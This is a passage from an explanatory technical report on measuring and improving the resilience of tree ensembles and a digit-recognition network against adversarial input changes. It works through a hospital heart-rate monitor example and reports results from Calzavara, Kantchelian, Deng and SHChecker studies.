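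To check every nearby input, Calzavara and colleagues first find all the regions where a tree could be unstable, without using any test data. They follow each branch of the tree and record which inputs reach it unaltered and which can reach it if an attacker pushes them across a threshold. If an unaltered input reaches a leaf with one label and an attacker can push it into a leaf with another, the tree is unstable on that input. In the example, the unstable inputs include all "stable" patients with heart rates above 90 and up to 95. If the classifier is robust on a test input and no nearby input falls in an unstable region, the test input is resilient.

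For an ensemble, the method starts with the unstable regions of the individual trees and checks whether the ensemble's label can change there. If the answer is unclear, it splits the region and tries again. It can stop at any time and treat the remaining regions as unstable, so the result is a lower limit on resilience. The analysis took less than a second for single trees, seconds for ensembles of nine trees, and about 16 minutes for ensembles of 17 trees, but it only has to run once per model.

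Calzavara and colleagues began by showing that measured robustness depends on the choice of test data. They made 100 alternative test sets by replacing each record with a random nearby one. For an ensemble of seven trees on diabetes data, robustness ranged from 0.630 to 0.701 across these sets, compared with 0.649 on the original. They then compared robustness and resilience for ordinary trees and for trees trained with TREANT, an algorithm that accounts for possible attacks. In this comparison, the attacker could change one feature.

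| Data and model | Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, nine trees | ordinary | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.617 |
| Diabetes, nine trees | TREANT | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.688 |
| Cod-RNA, one tree | ordinary | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330 |
| Cod-RNA, one tree | TREANT | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.641 |
| Breast cancer, one tree | ordinary | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer, one tree | TREANT | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |

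(The single trees have up to five tests on a path.)

In the last row, robustness exceeds resilience by almost 0.15. Calzavara and colleagues found nearby inputs with working attacks for enough records to account for this gap, so it is not just a result of the cautious method.

A monitor can also use the unstable regions to defend against attacks, by refusing to label any input in them and calling a nurse instead. If the attacker can change a reading equally far in both directions, every altered input that the attack causes to be mislabelled is itself in an unstable region, so the monitor catches it. However, the monitor also refuses to label patients whose unaltered readings are close to a threshold. For the seven-tree diabetes ensemble, the share of patients who get a correct label would fall from 71% to 63%.

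### Retraining on the attacks

A developer can also use the attacks to improve the model. The usual method is to add each altered input to the training data, with the label it had before the attack, and retrain the model. Kantchelian and colleagues made their boosted ensemble harder to defeat this way.

Retraining on a single attack point may not make the model much more resilient. Suppose the developer adds an input with a false heart rate of 96 to the tree monitor's training data and labels it "stable". Retraining might move the threshold from 95 to 96.5, but an attacker with a 10% budget can still reach 99. A list of attack regions is more useful because it includes the most extreme values the attacker can reach. But raising the threshold to 99 would also make the monitor miss patients who need treatment and whose heart rate really is 97.

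TREANT trains models with attacks in mind, but it works from a description of the attacker instead of a list of attacks. Robustness rose for 17 of the 18 models that Calzavara and colleagues tested and stayed the same for the other. On the Cod-RNA data, the single tree in the table became much more robust but lost about six percentage points of accuracy. On the breast-cancer data, the resilience estimate fell for five of six models even though robustness rose, possibly because training moved the thresholds just far enough to protect the records themselves but not their neighbours.

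Deng and colleagues compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with a version trained to resist changes to a few pixels. With five altered pixels, the number of images proved safe rose from 47 to 61, but the number without a known attack rose only from 68 to 70. The training clearly made the network easier to analyse, but it is less clear that the network became much harder to attack.

Retraining is least promising against attacks that also evade an anomaly detector. SHChecker's solver chooses false readings that look normal for patients who really have the condition the classifier wrongly reports. If an attack makes a stable patient look sick and the developer labels the false readings "stable", the classifier learns to label sick patients with similar readings "stable" too. No classifier can distinguish the stable patient from a sick one if all their readings are the same, so the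 hospital has to secure some of the sensors or add a measurement that the attacker cannot alter.
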